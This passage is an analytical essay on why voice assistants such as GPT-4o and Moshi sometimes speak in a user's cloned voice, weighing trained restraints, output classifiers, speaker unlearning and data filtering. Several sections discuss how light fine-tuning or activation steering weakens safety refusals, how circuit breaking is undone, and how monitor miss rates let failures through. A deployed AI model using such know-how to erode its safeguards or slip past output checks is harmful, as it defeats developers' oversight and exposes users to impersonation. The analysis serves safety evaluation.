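There is some evidence that real models behave in this additive way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it agreed with statements typical of personas it does not normally adopt. They changed its answers by putting N example answers in the context and by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. A formula of the form

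log-odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + as

predicted the results well, where b represents the model's initial tendency, s is the strength of the steering, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. On data they had held back, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Because the two influences add up in log-odds, the model's behaviour barely changed at first and then shifted quickly once the total came near zero.

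The formula describes average behaviour in a choice between two options, and steering had no clear effect in some other models. A voice spans hundreds of audio tokens and could go wrong in many ways, so a single margin is at best a summary.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured a margin much like m. They compared a model's highest score for a word that begins a refusal with its highest score for a word that begins a compliant answer. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the words' probabilities. After harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and further and outweighed it.

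Ten safety examples were enough to make such a weakened model refuse every harmful request in the test again, which would be surprising if it had lost the ability to recognise them. Guo and colleagues also restored 96.9% of the margin by copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the weakened one. This result is weak evidence about where the damage occurred. Little happens after the final layer except a fixed conversion into word scores, so replacing that layer's state would restore most of the margin wherever the damage was.

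A developer who can see a model's probabilities could detect a shrinking margin before failures became common. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts the risk of an unwanted behaviour when many more people use the model, based on the probability that each test query will produce it. For a voice assistant, the developer would record how close each reply came to using the wrong voice, including replies in the right one.

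### Few weights, but perhaps a wide margin

The starting margin of 7 and the fall of 3 are invented, and the argument depends heavily on them. If m were 20, the same fall would leave about one failure in 24 million replies. Even with an intact ability, ordinary disturbances are therefore dangerous only if the margin is small compared with the changes they cause.

The number of weights in a restraint is a poor guide to the size of its margin. The thinnest possible restraint would be a single number that subtracts 50 from the score of every wrong voice. Deleting that number would bring the ability back, but a cough or a passing lorry would have to shift the scores by about 50 to overcome it. Another restraint might be spread over billions of weights and leave a margin of only 2. Jain and colleagues' deletion of neurons is therefore good evidence about changes to the weights but weak evidence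 about noise. Qi and colleagues showed what can follow a bad start, but not how often ordinary conditions cause one.

How thin restraints are in the weights of larger models is also debatable. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly small changes to a model's weights, made in different directions, affect its refusals. They ranked the 64 most sensitive directions in each block of weights. On average, the top direction accounted for about 49% of the total sensitivity for refusal, compared with 27% for answering science questions, so refusal depends on relatively few directions.

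Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. Fine-tuning restricted to the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most was especially effective at teaching harmful behaviour, but also at teaching mathematics. When they removed these directions from an update that combined harmful and mathematical training, the models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

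These findings are compatible, since a restraint can depend on a few directions that useful abilities also use. But this overlap makes it hard to protect the restraint by keeping later training away from those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that harmless fine-tuning can curve towards sensitive directions even if it starts out avoiding them.

The small models may also be misleading because Jain and colleagues designed their counting data so that "count as before and add one" would work. Once a network learns that shortcut, training puts little pressure on it to change anything else. Training a speech model to use one voice offers no equally obvious shortcut. In some of their experiments, a higher learning rate also altered the original computation, so the wrapper is partly a result of fine-tuning at a low learning rate.

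Larger models provide better evidence that abilities can lie unused. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen1.5-7B, a pretrained model that solved 8.0% of the problems in a mathematics test. They extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with step-by-step reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model and added an adapted version to the smaller model's activity as it solved the problems. This raised its score to 20.1% without changing its weights. The method worked better when pretraining had taught the model more of the relevant skill, as one would expect if the method released an existing ability.

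*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that, across several models and datasets, training a model back towards an earlier state gave a lower training loss than training it forward to the later one. This suggests that earlier behaviour can be recovered after post-training, but these experiments used further training to recover it. The experiments did not test whether a noisy phone call could have a similar effect.

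## The view that training on one consistent voice is enough

Even if post-training leaves a model's other voices intact, the model can still keep to the approved voice as long as that voice is far more probable than any other. Défossez and colleagues at Kyutai take this position on Moshi. They write that using one consistent voice for Moshi during instruction tuning, the last training stage, is enough to guarantee "almost surely" that the model does not use another, with no further control while it runs.

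If training on one consistent voice is what keeps Moshi from using others, that restraint took little training. The last stage consisted of 30,000 steps on 2.7 hours of audio each, or 81,000 hours in all, which is roughly 1% of the audio the model processed in pretraining. The learning rate was 15 times lower than at the start of pretraining for Moshi's large network, and 100 times lower for its small one. By the reasoning of Luo and colleagues, such light training would hide the model's ability to produce other voices without erasing it. Kyutai claims only that Moshi does not use other voices.

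This could plausibly work because the user's voice varied at random in the last training stage while Moshi's stayed the same, so the user's voice contained no information about how Moshi should sound. If the network copied the user's voice into Moshi's channel, it would predict the wrong tokens, and training would correct the error.

### The test on 100 hours of conversation

Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker. They took each speaker's first segment as a reference, then used WavLM, a speaker-verification network, to measure how similar the voice in each of Moshi's later segments was to both references. A segment passed if it was closer to Moshi's reference than to the other speaker's. They left out segments that began in the first 15 seconds so that Moshi's reference would not be compared with itself.

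Of the 10,382 segments, 10,249 (98.7%) passed and 133 (1.3%) were nearer to the other speaker. The researchers also grouped the segments by start time to look for drift. The last column and bottom row below are not in their paper, but follow from its totals and rounded percentages.

| Start of segment | Segments | Nearer to Moshi's reference | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 seconds | 2,034 | 98.4% | 32–33 |
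| 25–30 seconds | 2,006 | 99.2% | 16–17 |
| 30–35 seconds | 1,998 | 99.1% | 17–18 |
| 35–40 seconds | 2,019 | 99.2% | 16–17 |
| 40–45 seconds | 1,994 | 99.3% | 13–14 |
| Any other time | 331 | 88–90% | 34–39 |

The pass rate does not fall between 20 and 45 seconds, and Kyutai concludes that Moshi's voice does not drift as a conversation goes on. However, if the totals in the bottom row cover the same segments as the time windows, at least a quarter of the failures occurred in the 3% of segments outside the windows. Those segments would have failed about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the rest.

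They must have started either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds, but Kyutai does not specify which. If they started early, Moshi was still settling into its voice and then kept to it, but if they started late, the voice became less reliable just after the last published window. At most 331 of the segments started after 45 seconds, so the test provides almost no evidence about longer sessions, such as one of ten minutes.

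### From segments to conversations

A failure rate of 1.3% per segment can mean very different things for a user, who hears many segments in one conversation. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 segments would be

1 − (1 − 0.0128)²⁰ ≈ 0.23.

Nearly one conversation in four would then contain a segment in which Moshi sounded more like the user than like itself, which would fall far short of "almost surely" keeping its own voice.

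But failures are probably not independent. A speech model tends to continue in the voice of the preceding audio, so one wrong segment makes another more likely, and the failures cluster in fewer conversations. If an affected conversation contains k wrong segments on average, the share of 20-segment conversations affected is 20 × 1.28% / k. That is about 26% when k is 1, 5% when k is 5, and 1.3% when a wrong voice lasts for the whole conversation. Kyutai published the number of wrong segments but not the number of conversations they came from, so we cannot tell which figure is closest.

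Some of the 133 failures may also be mistakes by the verifier. Short clips contain little speech to compare, and if the second speaker sounds like Moshi's actor, a clip will be about equally close to both references. If the verifier chose the wrong reference for 1.3% of correct segments, a model that never changed its voice would get the published result.

Kyutai could have estimated this error from the telephone calls it used to train Moshi, by comparing later segments of a caller's speech with the first segments of both callers. Because the callers' voices don't change, any segment the verifier matched to the other caller would be an error. Kyutai reports no such control, so its 1.3% could be mostly real voice switches or mostly measurement error.

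### Failures that would pass

The test can also miss real failures because it compares each segment with only two voices. A segment in a third voice passes if it is even slightly closer to Moshi's reference than to the other speaker's. For example, if Moshi's similarity to its own reference fell from 0.70 to 0.30 during a conversation while its similarity to the other speaker stayed at 0.15, every segment would pass even though the voice had changed a lot. The steady pass rate is therefore evidence that Moshi did not increasingly adopt the other speaker's voice, but not that its voice stayed the same.

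In *Turkish voice degrades to robotic tone in 12-2025 model*, a post on Google's forum, a developer reports that a preview version of Gemini 2.5's native audio model began in natural Turkish but became robotic and raspy after three or four sentences. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a voice can deteriorate without starting to sound like the user's.

The test has another gap because Kyutai compared Moshi's voice with its own first segment rather than with a recording of the actor. If Moshi started a conversation in the wrong voice and stayed in it, every segment would pass.

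The test conditions were probably also milder than ordinary use. The second speaker was synthetic, and Défossez and colleagues mention no noise, echo or interruptions in the test, although they had added noise and echo to the user's channel in training. The test may have contained none of the coughs and half-finished messages that OpenAI linked to some of GPT-4o's voice switches. Both sides of the argument would expect a low failure rate on clean synthetic speech, but they disagree about how far the rate rises when conditions get worse.

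### Is the single voice responsible?

Even if Moshi keeps to its voice as well as Kyutai believes, training on a single voice may not be the cause. Moshi also has a separate channel for its own speech, so it never has to continue directly from the user's audio in the same stream. To find out how much the single voice contributes, Kyutai would need to train an otherwise identical model with many voices on the assistant's channel and run the same test, but it reports no such comparison. MiMo-Audio's developers used many assistant voices and report breaks in timbre, but their model also puts both speakers in one stream, so it is a poor substitute for that comparison.

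GPT-4o is a possible counterexample to this view. OpenAI trained it just as consistently in one respect, since every ideal response used the voice in the system message, and the model still sometimes imitated users. However, it had to learn a harder rule than Moshi did. Moshi's correct voice was the same in every example, so the weights alone could specify it, whereas GPT-4o had to find the correct voice in a context that also contained the user's voice. Kyutai's claim could therefore be true of models with a single fixed voice but false of models that take their voice from a sample.

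Kyutai is more cautious about relying on fine-tuning to stop Moshi from reproducing its training data. Défossez and colleagues found that the model fine-tuned for conversation did not reproduce the most frequently repeated recording in its training data in any of 1,000 generations, but they warn that fine-tuning "could potentially be over-ridden" and may not be sufficient on its own. The same fine-tuning keeps Moshi to its voice, so the warning should apply there as well.

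### OpenAI's evidence on GPT-Live

OpenAI judged GPT-Live "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation, even without system-level safeguards, which gives the view some support from a much more widely used product. But OpenAI does not explain how it sets GPT-Live's voice, so the result could come from training on approved voices, the full-duplex design or something else.

The missing failure rate is a bigger problem. If testers observe no failures in n independent conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean conversations would rule out a rate above 0.3%, but it would take about 300,000 to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. Red teamers rarely hold that many, and OpenAI does not state how many they held. It also reports no separate result for the tests with disturbed audio.

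The card's scores don't measure the rate, because they cover only disallowed content. OpenAI reports scores on real users' recordings in six categories: sexual content, illicit behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance and self-harm. On illicit behaviour, for example, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97, while its predecessor scored 0.74. A companion evaluation with synthetic speech also covers hate and gore.

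Adding a voice score to the evaluation on real recordings would not show how often accidental voice switches happen in ordinary use either. OpenAI built each category around cases in which its older voice models had not responded ideally, and it cautions that the results do not reflect how often problems occur in practice. To estimate the rate of accidental switches, OpenAI would need a large random sample of conversations.

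OpenAI does not rely on training alone either. In the finished product, automated checks examine what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation, and they can interrupt a response or end the call. OpenAI says these checks look for unsafe content, but does not say whether they include a classifier for the speaker's identity like the one it built for GPT-4o.

### What other developers publish

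Most other developers provide even less evidence on this question. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces GPT-Realtime-2, a model that other companies can build into their own voice products. OpenAI reports gains on tests of reasoning about audio and following spoken instructions, but does not report any measure of whether the model keeps its voice. It also increased the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens to support longer sessions, which gives any drift in the voice more time to develop.

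Google's dialogue and translation models differ in how much their documentation covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model card for a dialogue model, lists results from three benchmarks, all on understanding, reasoning or tool use. One benchmark includes "self-consistency", which concerns what the model says over several turns, not how it sounds.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) lists voice drift among the faults evaluated, but gives no scores. It acknowledges that the translation model's voice may shift after long pauses, change gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The August update, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), no longer mentions changes of gender but keeps the other two warnings. Google does not explain the omission, which may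 reflect an improvement or just an edit.

These faults do not count directly against Kyutai's view, because the translation model apparently has no single voice to keep to. Getting stuck on one voice is a fault only if the output voice is supposed to change with the speaker. But a voice that shifts after a long pause is a good example of a harmless change causing trouble, since pauses are a normal part of conversation.

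Alibaba's Qwen team publishes the most figures on voices, but they mostly measure how well its models can copy them. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) evaluates speech mainly as if the model were a text-to-speech system, citing a "lack of relevant assessments". The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) also reports speaker similarity for voice cloning in many languages.

The Qwen team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) is more informative because it also covers a voice the developer has chosen. The team specifies the target voice in a system prompt and lightly fine-tunes the model on the target speaker. On an internal test of long speech, the resulting voice had a speaker similarity of 0.693, compared with 0.597 for the previous generation. This suggests that the newer model stays closer to its assigned voice over long passages. The team gives no score for genuine recordings on this test, so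 it is unclear how much the model could still improve.

The same model scored 0.820 in Chinese and 0.768 in English on a similarly named test of cloned voices. At face value, it reproduced a voice from a sample more faithfully than the voice it had been fine-tuned on. The two tests may use different speakers and reference clips, so the comparison is rough, but it does not support the idea that training fixes a voice more firmly than a prompt does.

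None of these scores measures whether a model switches to the user's voice. The Qwen team compares its model with text-to-speech systems, which read a given text aloud and do not hear a user. A model could score very well in this comparison and still imitate a user who coughed. If anything, the cloning scores indicate how convincing the imitation would be.

The larger difficulty for Kyutai's approach is that many products no longer have just one voice. Google's latest audio models, announced in December in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026), come with more than 2,000 voices. PersonaPlex, which shares Moshi's architecture, takes its voice from whatever sample the developer supplies. A developer could train a separate copy of the model for every voice, but training one model to speak in whichever voice it is assigned is far more practical. OpenAI trained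 GPT-4o to do this, but it sometimes spoke in a voice other than the one it was assigned.

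## The view that the restraint should not be relied on: checking the output or removing the ability

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep to its assigned voice and added a separate classifier that checks the output for cases where the training failed. Some speech researchers would go further and remove the ability to copy a voice, so that no restraint is needed. Both approaches address the concern that a restraint learned in training may fail under conditions nobody tested.

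### How well GPT-4o's voice classifier scores

The classifier checks the voice while GPT-4o is still speaking. OpenAI reports its recall, which is the share of real deviations it flags, and its precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are real deviations.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier caught every deviation in the test. How much this proves depends on the number of deviations, n, which OpenAI did not publish. If the classifier misses a share p of all deviations, its chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 deviations is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, and on 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

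The miss rate of an output check matters for a large service. Suppose the model switches voice in one conversation out of 10,000 and people hold a million conversations a day, which makes 100 switches daily. A check that misses 3% of them would let three reach users every day, and one that misses 0.3% would let through about one every three days.

OpenAI's test of the classifier included speech in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt, and recordings of various people. Only the clips with a voice from the prompt show the failure at issue, and they were probably the hardest to collect, since accidental switches are rare. If the test had 30 of them, a perfect score on those clips would rule out only miss rates above about 10%. OpenAI also counts only "meaningful" deviations, without defining how far a voice must stray to qualify, so it is unclear whether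 the classifier would flag slow voice drift.

### What the precision implies about false alarms

Precision is harder to interpret than recall because it depends on how common deviations are in the test. Suppose half of 1,000 test items were deviations. The classifier would have caught all 500, and a precision of 0.96 means it would also have raised about 21 false alarms on the other 500 items, a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

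In ordinary use, real deviations are far rarer than that. If one item in 1,000 is a deviation, the 999 normal items would produce about 42 false alarms at the same false-alarm rate, alongside one true alarm. Only about 2% of alarms would be true, and the figure is about the same for other languages.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumed make-up of the test. If deviations made up a share d of the test and the classifier caught all of them, the false-alarm rate is

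f = (1/precision − 1) × d/(1 − d).

| Share of deviations in the test (assumed) | False-alarm rate | True alarms, if one item in 1,000 is a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 38% | 0.3% |

OpenAI describes the scores as covering performance over a conversation. If the service cut off one normal conversation in 24, the complaints would have been hard to miss, so the real rate is probably well below 4%. Deviations may have been a small part of the test, or the normal items may have been unusually difficult.

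Low precision is also less of a problem here than in, say, a medical test, because a false alarm interrupts the user's conversation, while a miss can let through speech in a copied voice. A developer could make false alarms less disruptive by having the model generate the reply again instead of ending the conversation.

A badly set threshold can make a check on voices nearly useless. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple filter meant to stop a text-to-speech system from copying one protected speaker. The filter compared each incoming voice sample with recordings of that speaker. If any similarity exceeded 0.86, the default threshold of the verification network, it swapped the sample for someone else's. Similarity between sample and output fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for the protected speaker, but it also fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for everyone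 else, apparently because the filter treated almost everybody as the protected speaker. A version that was told who was protected left the others at 0.87.

GPT-4o's classifier has an easier task, because it only has to check whether the output matches one known preset voice. The filter's failure is still a good reason to publish the false-alarm rate as well as the precision.

### What an outside check adds

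The main advantage of checking the output with a classifier is that the conditions that make the model more likely to switch voices need not make the classifier worse at detecting a switch. Traffic noise on the user's line reaches the model, but the classifier receives only the model's speech. Fine-tuning the model changes its weights but not the classifier's.

If the model's failures and the classifier's failures are independent, their rates multiply. If a model switches voice in one conversation out of 1,000 and the classifier misses 0.3% of switches, a wrong voice gets through in about three conversations per million. The failures won't be fully independent. The classifier is most likely to miss a copied voice when the user happens to sound like the preset voice, though a listener would also be least likely to notice the switch then.

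Timing is a more awkward limitation, because a verification network needs some speech before it can check the voice. The system can either play the audio in the meantime, which lets the user hear the beginning of the wrong voice, or hold it back, which slows the conversation. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o replies after 320 milliseconds on average, so holding back three seconds of audio could make the wait about ten times as long, unless the model generates speech much faster than the system plays it.

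An output check also covers only the copies of a model that its developer runs. Kyutai released Moshi for anyone to download, and whoever runs it decides whether to check its output. This is one reason some researchers want the protection built into the weights.

### Making a model forget ten people

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, were the first to try unlearning on zero-shot voice cloning. They trained their own copy of VoiceBox, Meta's text-to-speech design, which learns by filling in masked stretches of a recording using the surrounding sound and the transcript. The training data was 50,000 hours of English speech, from which they picked ten speakers for the model to forget.

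Their best method, teacher-guided unlearning, uses the original model to produce its own training targets. Given a text but no voice sample, VoiceBox generates speech in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. Kim and colleagues generated speech this way and trained a copy of the model to produce it whenever it received a sample of one of the ten speakers to be forgotten. The other 80% of the training examples trained the copy to keep imitating the remaining speakers. The replacement voice is random because someone could reverse a fixed alteration, such as a lower pitch.

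They compared this with retraining the model from scratch without the ten speakers' recordings, and with two standard unlearning methods that push the model away from its old output. Word error rate is the percentage of words in the generated speech that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

| Model | Similarity, ten forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word error rate, forgotten speakers |
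|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2 |
| Reversed gradient | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Maximised divergence from the original | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4 |

After teacher-guided unlearning, the model's output was about as unlike the forgotten speakers as a stranger's voice would be. For comparison, pairs of real recordings of different people had an average similarity of 0.09, with a quarter of them above 0.17. Listeners' ratings of the likeness fell from 4.44 to 1.28 on a five-point scale. The method also worked on a speaker who had not been in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It required 145,000 further training steps, more than a quarter of the number used in pretraining.

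For a voice assistant, though, the second row of the table matters most. With only a three-second sample, a model that had never encountered the ten speakers copied them almost as well as one trained on their recordings. The model gets the sound of a person's voice from the sample and copies it using a general skill stored in its weights.

Teacher-guided unlearning trains the model to recognise ten voices and do something else when it hears them, but leaves it able to copy other voices. This is closer to a restraint than to removal, even though the restraint is in the weights. Deliberately retraining the model on 15 minutes of speech per forgotten speaker restored its ability to copy those speakers, with a score of 0.735, but it then became poor at copying anyone else. One minute of speech per speaker was not enough to restore the ability.

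### Longer lists and other models

Kim and colleagues' method worked less well when Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted it to StyleTTS2, another text-to-speech model, where it reduced similarity to a single forgotten speaker only from 0.88 to 0.77. They then designed a variant that takes its targets directly from recordings of other speakers, and added a penalty for any output close to a forgotten voice. The combination gave the strongest suppression, and they tried it with up to 100 speakers from the training data.

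| Speakers to forget | Similarity to them, before and after | Similarity for other speakers, before and after | Word error rate for forgotten speakers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 2.7 → 7.9 |
| 15 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 2.8 → 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.78 | 2.8 → 5.3 |

These similarities are much higher than Kim and colleagues' because the verification network is different. The best reference point is the filter that knew who was protected and substituted a stranger's voice, which scored 0.63 or 0.64. With 15 speakers, the method lowered similarity about two thirds of the way from a perfect copy's score to a stranger's. With one speaker, similarity fell to 0.48, well below the stranger's score, but word errors nearly tripled and a measure of naturalness fell from 4.27 to 3.38. Some of that low similarity probably reflects damaged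 speech more than a changed identity.

With 100 speakers, the method did not separate forgotten speakers from remembered ones well. When one output is picked at random from each group, the remembered speaker's output is the closer match to its own sample only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the space of voices becomes crowded, so pushing the output away from one forgotten speaker pushes it towards another.

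They also measured worst-case leakage. For each output, they took the highest similarity to anyone on the list except the person whose sample they had supplied. The average across outputs was 0.91 for most methods with 15 speakers and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100. Both results are above 0.86, the verification network's threshold for a match, and they call the problem unresolved.

I would not give those numbers much weight. The untouched model scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the same measure, and so did the perfect filter, whose output was in the voice of someone not on the list. With 15 or 100 people to compare against, the network will rate almost any voice as similar to one of them, so the scores are little evidence of whether the model still retains anyone's voice.

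*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) re-ran teacher-guided unlearning on a third model, F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, the model's similarity to ten speakers it was meant to forget had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510, and its similarity for other speakers had fallen from 0.678 to 0.549.

Their own method needs no training. They record the network's internal activity for 30 other speakers and average it, then find the direction S that leads from this average to the activity for the person who has opted out. While the model generates speech from that person's sample, they subtract 1.2 times the part of the activity X that lies along S:

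X′ = X − α(X · S)S, with α = 1.2.

If X is (3, 4) and S is (1, 0), then X · S is 3 and the new activity is (3 − 3.6, 4) = (−0.6, 4). The part that marked the speaker is now slightly below zero, and the rest is unchanged. The correction lowered speaker similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for speakers outside it, while the emotion in the voice stayed almost the same. It takes little compute and can begin as soon as someone opts out. But the system has to identify the speaker as someone on the list before applying it, so it depends on recognising voices, as a filter does.

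All of these methods suit a cloning service that wants to protect particular people. A voice assistant, however, should copy none of its users, and its developer cannot list them in advance. Extending speaker unlearning to every possible speaker would mean training the model to answer in its own voice whoever is talking. That would make it much the same as the restraint it was supposed to replace, because OpenAI and Kyutai already did roughly this in post-training, with varied user voices and an assigned voice for the assistant.

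### Removing the training data instead

A developer can also try to keep an ability from forming. Kyutai compared this approach with fine-tuning when it tested whether Moshi reproduces its training recordings. Défossez and colleagues found that a model trained on the raw data reproduced a much-repeated 16-second segment in 98.4% of generations when given its opening, and in 0.13% to 0.19% without any prompt, at ordinary settings for randomness. Removing frequent duplicates from the data brought both rates to zero.

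The model fine-tuned for conversation didn't reproduce the segment either, but the evidence for that model may be weaker. The paper gives 100,000 generations as its general protocol but 1,000 for the fine-tuned model. By the 3/n rule, finding no copies of the segment in 100,000 generations rules out a rate above 0.003%. Finding none in 1,000 rules out only a rate above 0.3%, which is higher than the raw model's rate without a prompt. A model that produced the segment in 0.19% of unprompted generations would still have about a 15% chance of producing none in 1,000.

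The larger difference is that fine-tuning may leave the model's memory of the segment in place, whereas deduplication gives the model little opportunity to memorise it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data removal on a larger scale, with text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining data. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats that required them to judge each answer separately, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

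O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text from Wikipedia, and the models' scores on the missing subject did not improve. When they did the same to a model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the network's internal activity on an unwanted topic, the model quickly lost its protection. This is some of the best evidence that preventing an ability from forming is safer than training a model to suppress it.

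Voice copying would be hard to prevent by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model can learn voice copying from nearly any recording of speech, so a filter would have to discard almost all recorded speech.

### The voice is already in the context

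Even a perfect filter on the training data would not stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and gave them to the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could read the facts there even though they had not learned them in training.

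Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues had made the general argument a year earlier, in *UnUnlearning* (2024). In their example, a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model that must not reason about tigers. The model still has the concepts of a cat, stripes and large size, which it needs for other animals, so anyone can restore the missing concept by describing a tiger as a big striped cat. They conclude that even a model that never saw the forbidden material needs a filter on its input and output. The paper reports no experiments, but the open-book test supports its argument for biology, and Kim and colleagues' retrained model supports it for speech.

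Voice assistants are an extreme case of this problem. Someone has to deliberately supply a missing biology paper, but every spoken question includes a sample of the user's voice. The model can clone that voice without any knowledge of the user stored in its weights. To remove this ability, a developer would have to stop the model from copying voices from its context, which the assistant also does to keep its own voice consistent from one sentence to the next. GPT-4o also gets its assigned voice this way.

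Circuit breaking did block the use of supplied text in O'Brien and colleagues' test. In principle, a similar method might stop a speech model from using the speaker's identity in the user's audio while leaving the assistant's own audio alone. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid the text version.

A more dependable option is to keep the user's voice from reaching the part of the system that generates speech. Older assistants, as Défossez and colleagues describe them, do this by turning the user's speech into text, having a language model write an answer, and passing the answer to a separate text-to-speech system. That last component never receives the user's audio, so it cannot copy the user's voice, however noisy the input is. The drawbacks are that replies typically take several seconds and that the text leaves out information such as emotion and accent. Using tokens that carry only words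 involves a similar trade-off.

### Uses that need the ability

Removing voice copying would also remove uses people want, such as translation that keeps the speaker's own voice. *Spatial Speech Translation* (2025) describes expressive translation, which preserves a speaker's vocal style and prosody, as one of the field's two main research directions, along with translation with little delay. Meta released a system in late 2023 that does both. A listener who hears three colleagues through such a system can tell who is talking, whereas without voice copying all three would speak in a stock voice.

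Repairing recordings is another. If a slammed door covers half a sentence, a model like VoiceBox can fill the gap with clean speech in the same voice. Kim and colleagues found that forgetting ten speakers made the model slightly worse at this, with similarity to the original speaker falling from 0.666 to 0.641. The variety of its speech suffered more. Its score on a measure of distance from real speech, where lower is better, rose from 170.2 to 177.8. Real recordings scored 164.4, so the model's gap from them more than doubled. Removing the skill altogether would presumably do much more damage than forgetting ten people.

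Making a model forget the speakers on a list could also be unfair to people who sound like them. Kim and colleagues raise this concern, but their results are reassuring. For voice samples that resembled a forgotten speaker's, similarity between sample and output fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. Lertpetchpun and colleagues' results with 100 speakers are less reassuring, since their strongest method made the model noticeably worse at copying everyone else.

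An output check also works poorly for translation. GPT-4o's classifier can treat any voice other than the preset one as an error, but a translator is supposed to use the user's voice. A check could confirm that the output matches the speaker's voice, but not that the speaker agreed to have it copied. A company that offers both a translator and an assistant could train two models and try to remove voice copying only from the assistant. If it uses one network for both, the ability has to stay, and the assistant still needs something to keep it from copying voices.

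## Why a model would switch to the user's voice: three explanations

The best way to stop an assistant from copying its users' voices depends on why it does so, which no developer has established. The model may start imitating the user's audio instead of the voice prompt, in which case a longer voice prompt might help. It may also lose track of whose turn it is and predict the user's next words in the user's voice, which better turn detection might prevent. Or its speech may break down in general, including its control of the voice, and a fresh context might help.

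### What each explanation predicts

| | Displaced voice prompt | Lost turn | General breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | The user's, or a blend of both | The user's | Distorted, or unlike either speaker |
| Words | A normal answer | Something the user might say next | Garbled, repetitive or missing |
| Onset | Gradual or sudden | Sudden, near an unclear turn boundary | Together with other faults |
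| More likely with | A short voice prompt and plenty of clear user speech | Cut-off or nearly silent turns | Anything that disrupts speech in general |

Displacement and a lost turn can sound the same, so the words are the best way to tell them apart. The difference matters for training. Let q be the probability that the model carries on as if the user were speaking, and r the probability that it uses the user's voice while giving its own answer. If it always uses the user's voice when it speaks as the user, then

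P(user's voice) = q + (1 − q)r.

Suppose q is 0.01% and r is 0.1%, for a total of about 0.11%. If more training in the approved voice cuts r to 0.0001%, the total falls to about 0.01%, nearly all of it from q. Further voice training would then achieve little, because in most of the remaining cases the model is mistakenly predicting the user's words and using the right voice for them.

### The "No!" clip

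The clip that OpenAI published best fits the explanation that the model lost track of whose turn it was. The model says "No!" in the middle of its answer, which would be strange as part of that answer but is how a user who disagreed might react. If the user's audio had only displaced the voice prompt, the model should have continued its answer in the new voice, without the outburst.

The order of events may point the same way. In *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user’s cloned voice during testing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one listener hears the "No!" in the assistant's original male voice, with a female voice only afterwards. If that is right, the model began speaking the user's side of the conversation before it switched to the user's voice. But this is one person's impression of a single shouted syllable. OpenAI writes in its caption that the model continues "the sentence",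 without specifying whose.

A general breakdown could explain the outburst, but not why the new voice resembled the tester's. A model that had simply lost control of its voice would be unlikely to produce the tester's by chance. It might default to copying the latest speech in its context, but then the breakdown would have led to displacement.

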